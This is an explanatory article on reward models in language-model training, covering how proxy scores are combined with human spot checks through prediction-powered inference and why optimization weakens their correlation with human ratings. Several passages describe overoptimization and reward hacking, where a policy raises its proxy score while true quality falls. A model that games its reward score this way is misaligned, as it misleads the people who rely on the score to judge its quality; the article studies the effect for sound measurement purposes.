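# How reward models lose their correlation with human judgment under optimization, and what that costs in human labels

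## What are reward models, human spot checks and overoptimization?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers of language models train it on human judgments and then use it in place of human judges, because computing a score costs much less than collecting a careful human rating. They use the scores to guide a language model's training and to evaluate the trained model. Since the scores contain errors, developers also ask people to rate a small sample of outputs, and can use these spot checks to correct the average score. The number of human ratings they need depends on how strongly the scores correlate with human ratings. Training a language model to earn higher scores tends to weaken this correlation, so the reward model saves less human work.

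The *policy* is the language model being trained, and the *reference policy* is the same model before optimization began. The reward model is a *proxy* for human judgment, so its output is the *proxy score*. The human judgment it should predict is the *gold label*.

### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer, and reward models learn from such comparisons. In an early version of the method, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers saw four outputs to one prompt and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Pairs are now the standard case. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: developers take a pretrained language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one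 number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and output $y$. They then assume that the chance of a person preferring output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices the labelers made. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of every size they tried did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

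Adding five points to every score changes none of the differences between scores, so it changes none of the formula's predictions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this as an identification problem, because comparisons can reveal only relative rewards, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book. A raw proxy score of 3.2 therefore corresponds to no particular human rating until someone matches the two scales.

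### Optimizing a policy against the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates outputs to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The cycle then repeats with the changed policy. Left alone, this procedure will also find outputs that score well for bad reasons, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_0$. The policy $\pi$ then maximizes

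$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. To compute it, one samples outputs from the optimized policy, takes for each the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and averages. Identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. Suppose instead that the new policy has dropped half of what the reference policy would have written, by probability, and doubled the probability of everything else. Each output that it now produces is twice as probable as before, and the KL divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

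*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of the same name, reports that the penalty made training more stable and reduced cases in which outputs earned high proxy scores but low human ratings. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, however, the penalty had the same effect on gold quality as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimize. The policy draws $n$ outputs to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Nothing about the policy's parameters changes, yet the outputs that come out of the procedure follow a different distribution from those that went in, and the standard formula for the KL divergence between the two is

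$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $n=4$ the KL divergence is about 0.64 nats, with $n=100$ about 3.6, and with $n=1{,}000$ about 5.9. Because it grows only logarithmically with $n$, Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed 60,000 candidates per prompt to reach 10 nats. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain. KL divergence is therefore a good measure of drift within one method, but it works poorly for comparing different methods.

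### Ten thousand scores and two hundred ratings

Suppose a team trains a policy by reinforcement learning and saves a copy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. For each checkpoint, it collects one output for each of 10,000 prompts and scores them all with the reward model. It can afford human labels for only 200 of these outputs, which it picks at random and has people rate from 1 to 7. The team wants to know the mean rating people would give the current policy if they could rate every output.

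At each round of training Llama 2, Meta's developers chose among candidate models by their reward-model scores, to save money and time, and used human raters only for the major versions. They had first checked the reward models against ratings by three annotators on a 7-point scale and found them well calibrated overall. But they were concerned that their own reward model might favor a policy trained on it, so they also used GPT-4 to judge Llama 2 against ChatGPT. Llama 2's win rate was lower with GPT-4 as the judge, though still above 60% for the latest version.

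The imaginary team could ignore the human labels and report the mean proxy score. Suppose that, before training, it sensibly rescaled the scores to match human ratings of the reference policy's outputs. For the current checkpoint, the rescaled scores average 5.6, while the true mean rating, which the team does not know, is 5.2. The gap is a *bias*, an error that stays in the same direction however many outputs the team scores. Another 90,000 scores would make the estimate more precise but leave it about 0.4 too high.

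There are two good reasons to expect such a gap. First, the reward model learned from an early policy's outputs, most of them mediocre. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason scores can become miscalibrated at the high end, where an optimized policy's outputs tend to fall. Second, selecting outputs by score favors those whose scores are too high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use a toy case in which the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, outputs that score two points above average are, on average, only one point better than average, and the other point is noise.

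The team could instead ignore the proxy and average its 200 human labels. The average of a random sample is not systematically too high or too low, but it is noisy. The amount of noise depends on the *variance* of the ratings, which is their average squared distance from the mean rating. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is measured in rating points. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the mean of 200 labels has a standard error (its typical distance from the true mean) of $1.5/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.11 points. The 95% *confidence interval* is then the sample mean plus or minus 0.21 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true mean in 95 out of 100 repeated samples.

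Successive checkpoints often differ by less than this margin. When two checkpoints are compared using 200 separate labels for each, the margin on their difference grows to about 0.29 points, so a real improvement of 0.2 points would be easy to miss. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 800 labels per checkpoint. Some of the noise comes from disagreement between raters. In the helpfulness ratings of Llama 2, agreement between raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a standard index where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest when the models being compared were close in quality.

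The reward model's estimate is stable but wrong, while the estimate from human spot checks is right on average but varies from sample to sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes the same dilemma in machine translation, where researchers have long reported human and automatic evaluations side by side without combining them in one estimate.

Combining them is simple in principle. The team compares the ratings and scores of its 200 labeled outputs and finds that the ratings are on average 0.4 points lower. It subtracts 0.4 from the mean of all 10,000 scores and gets an estimated mean rating of 5.2. The team now needs the human labels only to estimate the average gap between rating and score. If the scores follow the ratings closely, the gap varies much less from output to output than the ratings do.

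*Correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how well a straight line captures the relation between two quantities. It is 1 if they rise together exactly along a line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A constant bias doesn't affect it. A reward model that scored every output exactly two points higher than human raters did would correlate perfectly with their ratings, and a handful of labels would be enough to correct it.

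If the correlation in the running case is 0.8, and a one-point rise in score still goes with a one-point rise in rating on average, the gap between rating and score has a standard deviation of 0.9, compared with 1.5 for the ratings themselves. The margin shrinks from 0.21 to about 0.13. Without the scores, the team would need about 540 labels to get that margin. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be 0.20 even after the best possible rescaling, so the 10,000 scores would add almost nothing.

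The general method is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that PPI yields valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions, and that better predictions give narrower intervals. *PPI++* (2023) added a weight that shifts the estimate towards the human labels when the predictions are poor. The next section gives the formula and explains why the saving in human labels is roughly the square of the correlation.

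### When optimization goes too far

The team's estimate was 0.4 points too high before correction, but that doesn't imply that training had made the policy worse. In the toy case of quality plus noise, true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. By contrast, *overoptimization* means pushing a policy so hard towards a high proxy score that its true quality gets worse. The resulting pattern, in which the proxy score keeps rising while gold quality falls, is called *Goodhart divergence*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a similarly strict definition, under which overoptimization begins only where a further increase in the proxy reward lowers the true one. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does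 well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may earn high proxy scores on new prompts too, because the problem is in the score itself.

In an early example of this pattern, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained summarization policies with increasing amounts of optimization and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but beyond a certain point the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

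Mapping such a decline in detail takes more human labels than most researchers can pay for, so much of the later evidence comes from experiments that replace the human judges with a model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller proxies on its labels. They could then get the judge's label, called the gold label, for any output. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They treat KL divergence as a budget. In their theoretical model, the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, so ten times as much data adds about 2.3 nats. These experiments are cheap and exact, but a fixed network is a far more consistent judge than a group of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave the test with human preferences to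 future work.

The team with 200 labels could misread the summarization result. The anti-correlation there was across policies, so people liked the policies with higher predicted preference less. The number of labels the team saves depends on the correlation among the outputs of a single checkpoint. That correlation can fall while the policy is still improving, so a fall may mean that the policy is getting worse or only that the proxy has become less useful for measurement. The team needs to know how fast its saving will shrink as training continues, how to notice this with so few labels, and whether the fall means that true quality is diverging from the score.

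## How many human labels does a correlated score save?

The fraction of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the scores and the labels. A correlation of 0.9 saves about 81% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9%. A short derivation gives both this rule and the best weight to put on the scores.

### Correcting for a lucky sample

The 200 outputs that people rated are a random sample, but by chance they may be better than the checkpoint's usual output. The team can't detect this from the ratings alone, but it can from the scores, which it also has for the other 9,800 outputs. If the labeled outputs have a mean score of 5.8 and the unlabeled ones a mean of 5.6, the labeled sample is probably a little too good, and the team should lower its estimate of the mean rating. The size of the correction depends on how closely the ratings follow the scores.

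Write $g_i$ for the gold label of labeled output $i$, $s_i$ for its proxy score, and $\tilde s_j$ for the score of unlabeled output $j$. With $n$ labeled and $N$ unlabeled outputs, the PPI estimate of the mean rating is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde s_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_i-\lambda s_i\right).$$

The tuning coefficient $\lambda$ is the weight on the proxy. To get the estimate, the team subtracts the proxy's mean score on the labeled data from its mean score on the unlabeled data, multiplies the difference by $\lambda$, and adds the result to the mean of the 200 ratings. At $\lambda=1$ this is the team's earlier correction by the average gap, and at $\lambda=0$ it is just the mean rating. With $\lambda=0.6$, the team would lower its mean rating by 0.12 points.

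Any $\lambda$ gives an unbiased estimate, as long as the labeled outputs are a random draw from the same checkpoint's outputs and the team fixes $\lambda$ without looking at their labels. Let $\mu_g$ be the true mean rating and $\mu_s$ the true mean score. Over repeated samples, the first term averages $\lambda\mu_s$ and the second averages $\mu_g-\lambda\mu_s$, so their sum averages $\mu_g$. Systematic errors in the reward model enter both terms with opposite signs and cancel.

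The choice of $\lambda$ does affect the noise. The two terms come from separate outputs, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac{\lambda^2\sigma_s^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_g^2-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,s)+\lambda^2\sigma_s^2}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the variances of labels and scores, and $\mathrm{Cov}(g,s)$ is their covariance, which equals the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations. Raising $\lambda$ removes variation that labels and scores share, but it also brings in the scores' own variation. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero finds the balance:

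$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,s)}{\sigma_s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n/N}.$$

The first factor is the slope from a linear regression of gold labels on proxy scores, so it is the change in rating that goes with one extra point of score. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best weight is almost exactly this slope. Putting $\lambda^*$ back into the variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*})=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right).$$

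Human labels alone would give a variance of $\sigma_g^2/n$, so the bracket is the share of that variance that remains, and it never exceeds one. Because the correlation is squared, a negative correlation also saves labels, in which case $\lambda$ is negative.

In practice the team doesn't know the slope and estimates it from the same 200 labels. This introduces a slight bias, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a few hundred labels the bias hardly matters, although a badly estimated or outdated $\lambda$ can still waste labels.

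The idea is much older than PPI. In simulation studies, a *control variate* is a quantity that correlates with the one of interest and whose mean is known. If its sample mean comes out too high, the analyst adjusts the estimate of interest accordingly. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) traces the technique to a 1981 paper by Lavenberg and Welch. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) brought it to the evaluation of language systems five years before PPI appeared. The textbook version assumes the control's mean is known exactly, whereas PPI estimates it from $N$ scores, and the factor $N/(n+N)$ accounts for the error in that estimate.

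### What 200 labels are worth

For the running case, $N/(n+N)$ is 0.98, whether $N$ is 9,800 unlabeled outputs or rounded up to 10,000. If the correlation is 0.6, the variance falls to 65% of its human-only value. The effective sample size is then about 309, meaning that the 200 labels give an estimate as precise as about 309 would without the score. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is only about 219.

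Tuning the weight matters most when the correlation is weak. Suppose the scores and the ratings have the same standard deviation, and the standard error without the scores is 0.106 points. With a correlation of 0.6, the best weight of 0.59 reduces the standard error to 0.085, and an untuned weight of 1 reduces it to 0.096. With a correlation of 0.3, the best weight of 0.29 reduces it only to 0.101, and a weight of 1 raises it to 0.126. A team that subtracted the average gap from the mean score, which is the same as using a weight of 1, would then get a more precise estimate from the human ratings alone.

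Scoring more than 9,800 unlabeled outputs would barely help. Two hundred give half of the possible variance reduction, 2,000 give 91%, and 9,800 give 98%. At a correlation of 0.6, an unlimited number would raise the effective sample size only from 309 to about 313. With no unlabeled outputs, the scores are useless because the team has nothing to compare the labeled outputs' mean score with.

For abundant scores, the table gives the saving and the sample multiplier, which is the effective sample size divided by the number of actual labels. It also gives the effective sample size in the running case.

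| Correlation | Label saving | Sample multiplier | 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.3 | 970 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0 | 385 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.3 | 265 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.1 | 219 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.01 | 202 |

The multiplier, $1/(1-\rho^2)$, falls fastest when the correlation is high. The team loses the equivalent of 585 labels per checkpoint when the correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.7, but only 17 when it drops from 0.3 to 0.1. A modest fall in an excellent proxy's correlation therefore loses the team more labels than the complete collapse of a mediocre one's.

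Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned the same formula into a planning rule: the number of labels a study needs falls by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions explain. They warn that some software computes $R^2$ from the raw prediction error, which also rises when the proxy is on the wrong scale. PPI corrects the scale, so that version of $R^2$ can understate the saving but never overstates it.

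Under the rule, human-only evaluation would take about 880 labels per checkpoint to give the team an 80% chance of detecting the 0.2-point improvement it was likely to miss. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and separate outputs for the two checkpoints. Adding a score with a correlation of 0.6 reduces the number to about 580, and one with a correlation of 0.3 to about 810.

Running both checkpoints on the same prompts usually helps more. The team can estimate the average difference in rating directly, which cancels out the effect of prompts that tend to draw good or bad answers from any policy. The relevant correlation is then between *differences* in rating and *differences* in score. Chen and colleagues point out that this correlation can be high when the correlation within each checkpoint is moderate, or moderate when the correlation within each checkpoint is high. In the machine-translation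 study cited in the previous section, Gao and colleagues found that giving up shared inputs raised the variance of the PPI estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

### Savings in practice

Most published savings fall in the lower half of the table. Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. As proxies, they used the automatic metrics of the time, most of which count the words an output shares with a reference text. These metrics cut the cost of evaluation by 7% to 13%, a sample multiplier of about 1.08 to 1.15, with individual cases slightly outside that range. In the question-answering test, one metric tracked human judgment well in comparisons between whole systems, but its correlation with human judgment among a single system's answers was only 0.31. The saving depends on the correlation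 within a system.

Modern reward models do somewhat better. Zhou and colleagues estimated how often people prefer one language model's answers to another's, using two public datasets, Chatbot Arena (33,000 human judgments on 20 models) and MT Bench (about 3,400 on six). For every pair of models with at least 100 human judgments, they computed the squared correlation between human preferences and those of an automatic evaluator, and averaged over pairs. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 and a reward model with 8 billion parameters each saved 12.2% of the labels. On MT Bench, GPT-4 saved 11.9% and the reward model saved 9.6%.

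They then finetuned two reward models on the existing human judgments. To imitate the arrival of a new language model, they left out all judgments involving one model and measured the saving in human labels on comparisons with that model. Finetuning raised the saving from one 8-billion-parameter reward model from 8.3% to 24.8% on Chatbot Arena and from 7.5% to 12.6% on MT Bench. Even the largest saving corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5. Finetuning helped even though the reward model had not seen the left-out model's outputs in finetuning, but nobody had optimized the left-out model against the reward model.

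The squared correlation also predicted the real saving accurately. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 small sets of human labels from their data at each set size and measured the error of the estimated win rate. When they reduced the label counts on the human-only error curve by the predicted saving, the curve matched the one for the combined method. A team can therefore estimate its saving from a pilot sample before it pays for a full evaluation.

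Gao and colleagues use the same quantity to choose among automatic metrics. Their Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio is the squared correlation between human and metric score differences, averaged over every pair of translation systems. They applied it to six datasets from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, each with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 metrics. It ranked the metrics substantially differently from rankings based on how well each metric orders whole systems, so a metric that is good at picking the best system doesn't necessarily save the most labels.

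To test the estimates, the researchers treated each dataset as a complete population and repeatedly drew 20 to 200 labeled and 800 unlabeled examples from it. PPI intervals were narrower than human-only intervals and still contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. MetricX, a learned metric, narrowed the PPI intervals much more than BLEU, an older word-overlap metric. Intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a language-model metric, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

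### Noise in the human labels

Even a perfect reward model can't save 100% of the labels, because people disagree. One rater may give an output a 4 and another a 6, and a model can't predict from the prompt and output which rater was asked. Chaganty and colleagues split the variance of the labels into two parts: differences in quality between outputs, where quality means the average rating over infinitely many raters, and disagreement between raters about the same output. Let $\gamma$ be the variance from disagreement divided by the variance from quality. A proxy that predicted the average rating perfectly would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+\gamma}$ with single labels, so the largest possible saving is $1/(1+\gamma)$.

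In their data this ceiling was often low. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, $\gamma$ was 1.00, so a perfect proxy could save at most half the labels. For fluency, $\gamma$ was 1.23 and the maximum saving was 45%. If disagreement made up half of the rating variance in the running case, 200 labels could be worth at most about 390.

Asking people a different question can raise the maximum saving. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to correct each summary and measured how much they had changed, $\gamma$ fell to 0.36 and the maximum saving rose to 74%. But a correction cost about \$0.40 per summary, compared with \$0.15 for ratings, and it measures something slightly different from perceived quality. Having two people rate each output raises the correlation, but spreading the same number of ratings over twice as many outputs gives an estimate at least as precise if raters err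 independently.

The ceiling matters for experiments that replace human judges with a model. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4's preferences as the gold labels on Chatbot Arena, a reward model with 2 billion parameters saved 22.8% of the labels, compared with 10.6% when the gold labels came from humans. The other two reward models tested also saved more GPT-4 labels than human labels on both benchmarks. The likely reasons are that GPT-4's judgments are less noisy and that GPT-4 shares biases with the reward models. Either way, savings measured with a model as the judge probably overstate what a team would save on human labels.

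### When the judge is no better than the policy

There is a further limit on savings when gold labels have only two values, such as pass or fail. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge agrees with the gold labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, using the judge can save at most half the labels. They were considering new models that may be better than any available judge.

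A good model fails rarely, so even a small error rate in the judge is large compared with the model's failure rate. Take a policy that succeeds on 900 of 1,000 prompts and a judge that agrees with the gold labels on 900 of them. At best, the judge flags all 100 failures and its 100 errors are false alarms on good outputs, so half of its flags are wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the gold labels is then 0.44, which reduces the human labels needed by 44%. If failures become rarer and the judge's errors fall to match, this best case approaches 50% but never reaches it.

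The theorem assumes that the gold labels and judge scores are two-valued, that the labeled outputs are drawn uniformly at random, and that $0.5\le a\le b$, where $a$ is the judge's rate of agreement with the gold labels and $b$ is the model's true success rate. Under these conditions, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than PPI with the best $\lambda$, so none can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two. A similar limit holds if the judge reports a graded score, such as a probability, but the proof then covers only PPI, and other estimators might do better. The limit is higher if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, and is a factor of four if it makes half as many.

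Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. With two-valued scores, the multiplier exceeded two only when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. It often stayed well below two, even when the judge was better than the model being judged. Graded scores from Llama 3.1 405B raised the multiplier slightly, to just above two for the smaller Llama 3 70B. They also report that in earlier work with PPI, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled.

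The theorem doesn't cover the 7-point ratings in the running case, but it often covers win rates and safety checks. Dorner and colleagues say developers might get around the limit if judging an output is much easier than producing it, or if they have plenty of data for training a specialized evaluator. Reward models are specialized evaluators, so the theorem doesn't rule out large savings for them. However, Zhou and colleagues' 24.8% saving after finetuning suggests that large savings are hard to get, at least for open-ended conversation.

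High agreement between a judge and humans does not guarantee that the judge saves any labels. Suppose that 95% of a policy's outputs are acceptable, and a judge approves 95% of them at random. The judge agrees with people on about 90% of outputs, and its average score is exactly right, but its scores have zero correlation with the gold labels, so it saves no labels. Agreement is high only because nearly every output is acceptable, as happens when training succeeds.

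## Why does the correlation fall when a policy is optimized against the score?

The correlation between a reward model's scores and human ratings depends on which outputs are rated, and optimizing a policy changes its outputs. The same reward model can therefore correlate at 0.6 with human ratings of the reference policy and at 0.3 with ratings of the policy trained on its scores. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a definition of reward hacking that allows for this drop. The proxy must correlate with true reward under the reference policy, but not necessarily after optimization. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

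The correlation that remains after optimization depends on how widely the scores vary, how steeply quality rises with the score, and how much of the variation in quality the score doesn't explain.

### Spread, slope and residual variance

The best-fitting straight line through a plot of gold labels against proxy scores splits each label $g$ into a part that follows from the score $s$ and a remainder:

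$$g = a + b\,s + e.$$

Here $b$ is the regression slope from the previous section. The residual $e$ has zero correlation with the score, so the variances of the two parts add up to the variance of the labels. The squared correlation is the share that comes from the score:

$$\rho^2=\frac{b^2\sigma_s^2}{b^2\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the proxy scores and $\sigma_e^2$ is the residual variance. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026), which is about finding the best of several options from noisy rewards and cheap scores, relies on the same split. Each option there has its own correlation, and a reward model likewise has a separate one for each checkpoint.

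According to the identity, the correlation can fall because the score variance shrinks, the residual variance grows or the slope shrinks. If scores and labels are both measured in standard deviations of the reference policy's outputs, a correlation of 0.6 means a slope of 0.6, a score variance of 1 and a residual variance of 0.64. Halving the score variance or doubling the residual variance lowers the correlation to 0.47. Halving the slope lowers it to 0.35, because the identity uses the square of the slope. These comparisons only make sense if the units of the score stay fixed, since multiplying every score by ten would divide the slope by ten without changing the correlation.

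The residual variance includes disagreement between raters, so the correlation also falls if the policy starts writing outputs that raters disagree on more.

### Best-of-n narrows the range of scores

In the simplest case, the standardized scores and gold labels of the candidate answers to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. An answer with score $s$ then has an expected label of $0.6s$, with a variance of 0.64 around it. Best-of-n picks the winner by score alone, so the winner's label has the same distribution as the label of any other answer with that score. Selection therefore changes only the distribution of the scores, and the slope stays at 0.6 and the residual variance at 0.64.

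Winning scores are higher than ordinary ones and vary less. A University of Washington table of normal order statistics gives 1.54 as the expected value of the highest of ten draws. Numerical integration gives its variance as about 0.344, compared with 1 for a single draw. The highest of 100 has a mean of 2.51 and a variance of about 0.184. About 87% of these winners fall between 1.5 and 3, because scores above 3 are so rare that 100 candidates usually include none, and a score below 1.5 is almost never the highest.

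Statisticians call the effect on the correlation *range restriction*. For example, a university entrance exam may predict performance well among all applicants but poorly among admitted students, because those students all had similar marks. The table applies the identity to best-of-n.

| Candidates per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Variance of winning score | Squared correlation | Correlation | Rise in mean gold quality (standard deviations) |
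|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.492 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.344 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.184 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.124 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.94 |

Most of the loss in correlation comes early. With only four candidates, the squared correlation falls by 40%, and so does the label saving. At $n=100$ the correlation has roughly halved, although the outputs are better than at any smaller $n$ and a given difference in score still means as much as it did before optimization. The correlation falls because fewer large differences in score remain.

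The bunching depends on the upper tail of the scores. An exponential distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal. R-bloggers' *variance of an exponential order statistics* (2016) notes that the gaps between its successive ranked values are themselves exponential, and the gaps near the top are the widest. The variance of the highest of $n$ scores is therefore $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}$ times that of a single score, so it grows with $n$. With the same starting correlation of 0.60 and a straight-line relation, best-of-10 would raise the correlation to 0.68. For scores with a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit, the variance at $n=10$ falls to 8% of its original value, and the correlation falls to 0.21.

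Real scores seem closer to the normal case. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal, with a somewhat longer tail on the low side. For a reward model like this one, best-of-n should lower the correlation even if the reward model has no particular weakness to exploit.

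### Reweighting by the score leaves the spread alone

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at a different distribution. If the policy could take any form at all, the objective from the first section would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy reweights the reference policy's outputs by the exponential of their scores divided by the penalty $\beta$. When one output scores one point higher than another, this multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e^{1/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization.

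If the reference policy's scores are normal with variance 1, their density is proportional to $e^{-s^2/2}$. Multiplying it by $e^{s/\beta}$ and completing the square gives a density proportional to $e^{-(s-1/\beta)^2/2}$, which is the same bell curve shifted up by $1/\beta$. The variance of the scores, the slope and the residual variance are all unchanged, so the correlation stays at 0.6 however weak the penalty is.

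The KL divergence of this shift is $1/(2\beta^2)$, so exponential reweighting can be compared with best-of-100 at the same divergence, 3.6 nats. Reweighting raises the mean score by 2.69 and mean gold quality by 1.61, compared with 2.51 and 1.50 for best-of-100. It also keeps a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.31. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, where gold rewards are normally distributed, no policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can gain more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations of gold reward. This limit is 2.69 at 3.6 nats, so the reweighted policy gets 60% of the maximum from a proxy with a correlation of 0.6.

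The two methods differ because best-of-n can only return an answer it has drawn. A score above 4 occurs about once in 32,000 draws from the reference policy, so only 0.3% of best-of-100 winners score that high. Nearly 10% of the reweighted policy's outputs do.

This immunity depends on how the scores are scaled. If developers first convert the scores to percentiles, the rankings don't change, so best-of-n returns the same answers. Exponential reweighting behaves differently, because percentiles have an upper limit and the outputs pile up just below it. When optimization is strong, the result is close to best-of-n with $n$ around $1/\beta$. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show how close the two methods are by using a version of best-of-n in which the number of candidates is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution.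 For uniformly distributed scores, this version stays within 0.007 nats of the optimal reweighted policy with the same mean score.

For any distribution of scores, the variance after reweighting equals the rate at which the mean score rises with $1/\beta$. If the mean score for a prompt levels off as the penalty weakens, the scores for that prompt must be getting closer together.

Khalaf and colleagues also explain that a language model cannot reach the exact optimum in practice, because choosing each next word would require a sum over every possible continuation. Training only approximates the optimum, using a network of limited flexibility and a limited number of updates. The normal calculation therefore does not show that reinforcement learning will preserve the correlation, but it does show that the score can rise without the correlation falling, and that two policies with the same KL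 divergence can have very different correlations.

### Outputs leave the region the reward model learned from

So far we have assumed that the slope and the residual variance are the same at every score. This assumption becomes harder to defend as the policy moves away from the outputs the reward model was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama describe the problem as *covariate shift* under misspecification in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the true relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Misspecification means that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgment exactly.

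A misspecified reward model has to compromise, and training finds the compromise that works best for the reference policy's outputs. A different one would generally work best for the optimized policy's outputs. Write $L_\pi(\theta)$ for the average prediction error, on comparisons between outputs of policy $\pi$, of a reward model with parameters $\theta$. If $\theta_0$ minimizes this error for the reference policy and $\theta_\pi$ minimizes it for the current one, then

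$$L_\pi(\theta_0)\ge L_\pi(\theta_\pi).$$

Ackermann and colleagues point out that the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. More comparisons from the reference policy do not close the gap, because they only bring the reward model closer to $\theta_0$.

An invented example shows how this affects the correlation. In it, the reward model can measure only an output's length $x$, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. People like longer answers up to a point, and their expected rating is $x-x^2/8$ plus a constant, which peaks at $x=4$. On the reference policy's outputs, the straight line that best predicts rating from length has a slope of 1, so the reward model learns to score every output by its length. Ratings also depend on other qualities and differ between people, which lowers the starting correlation to 0.6.

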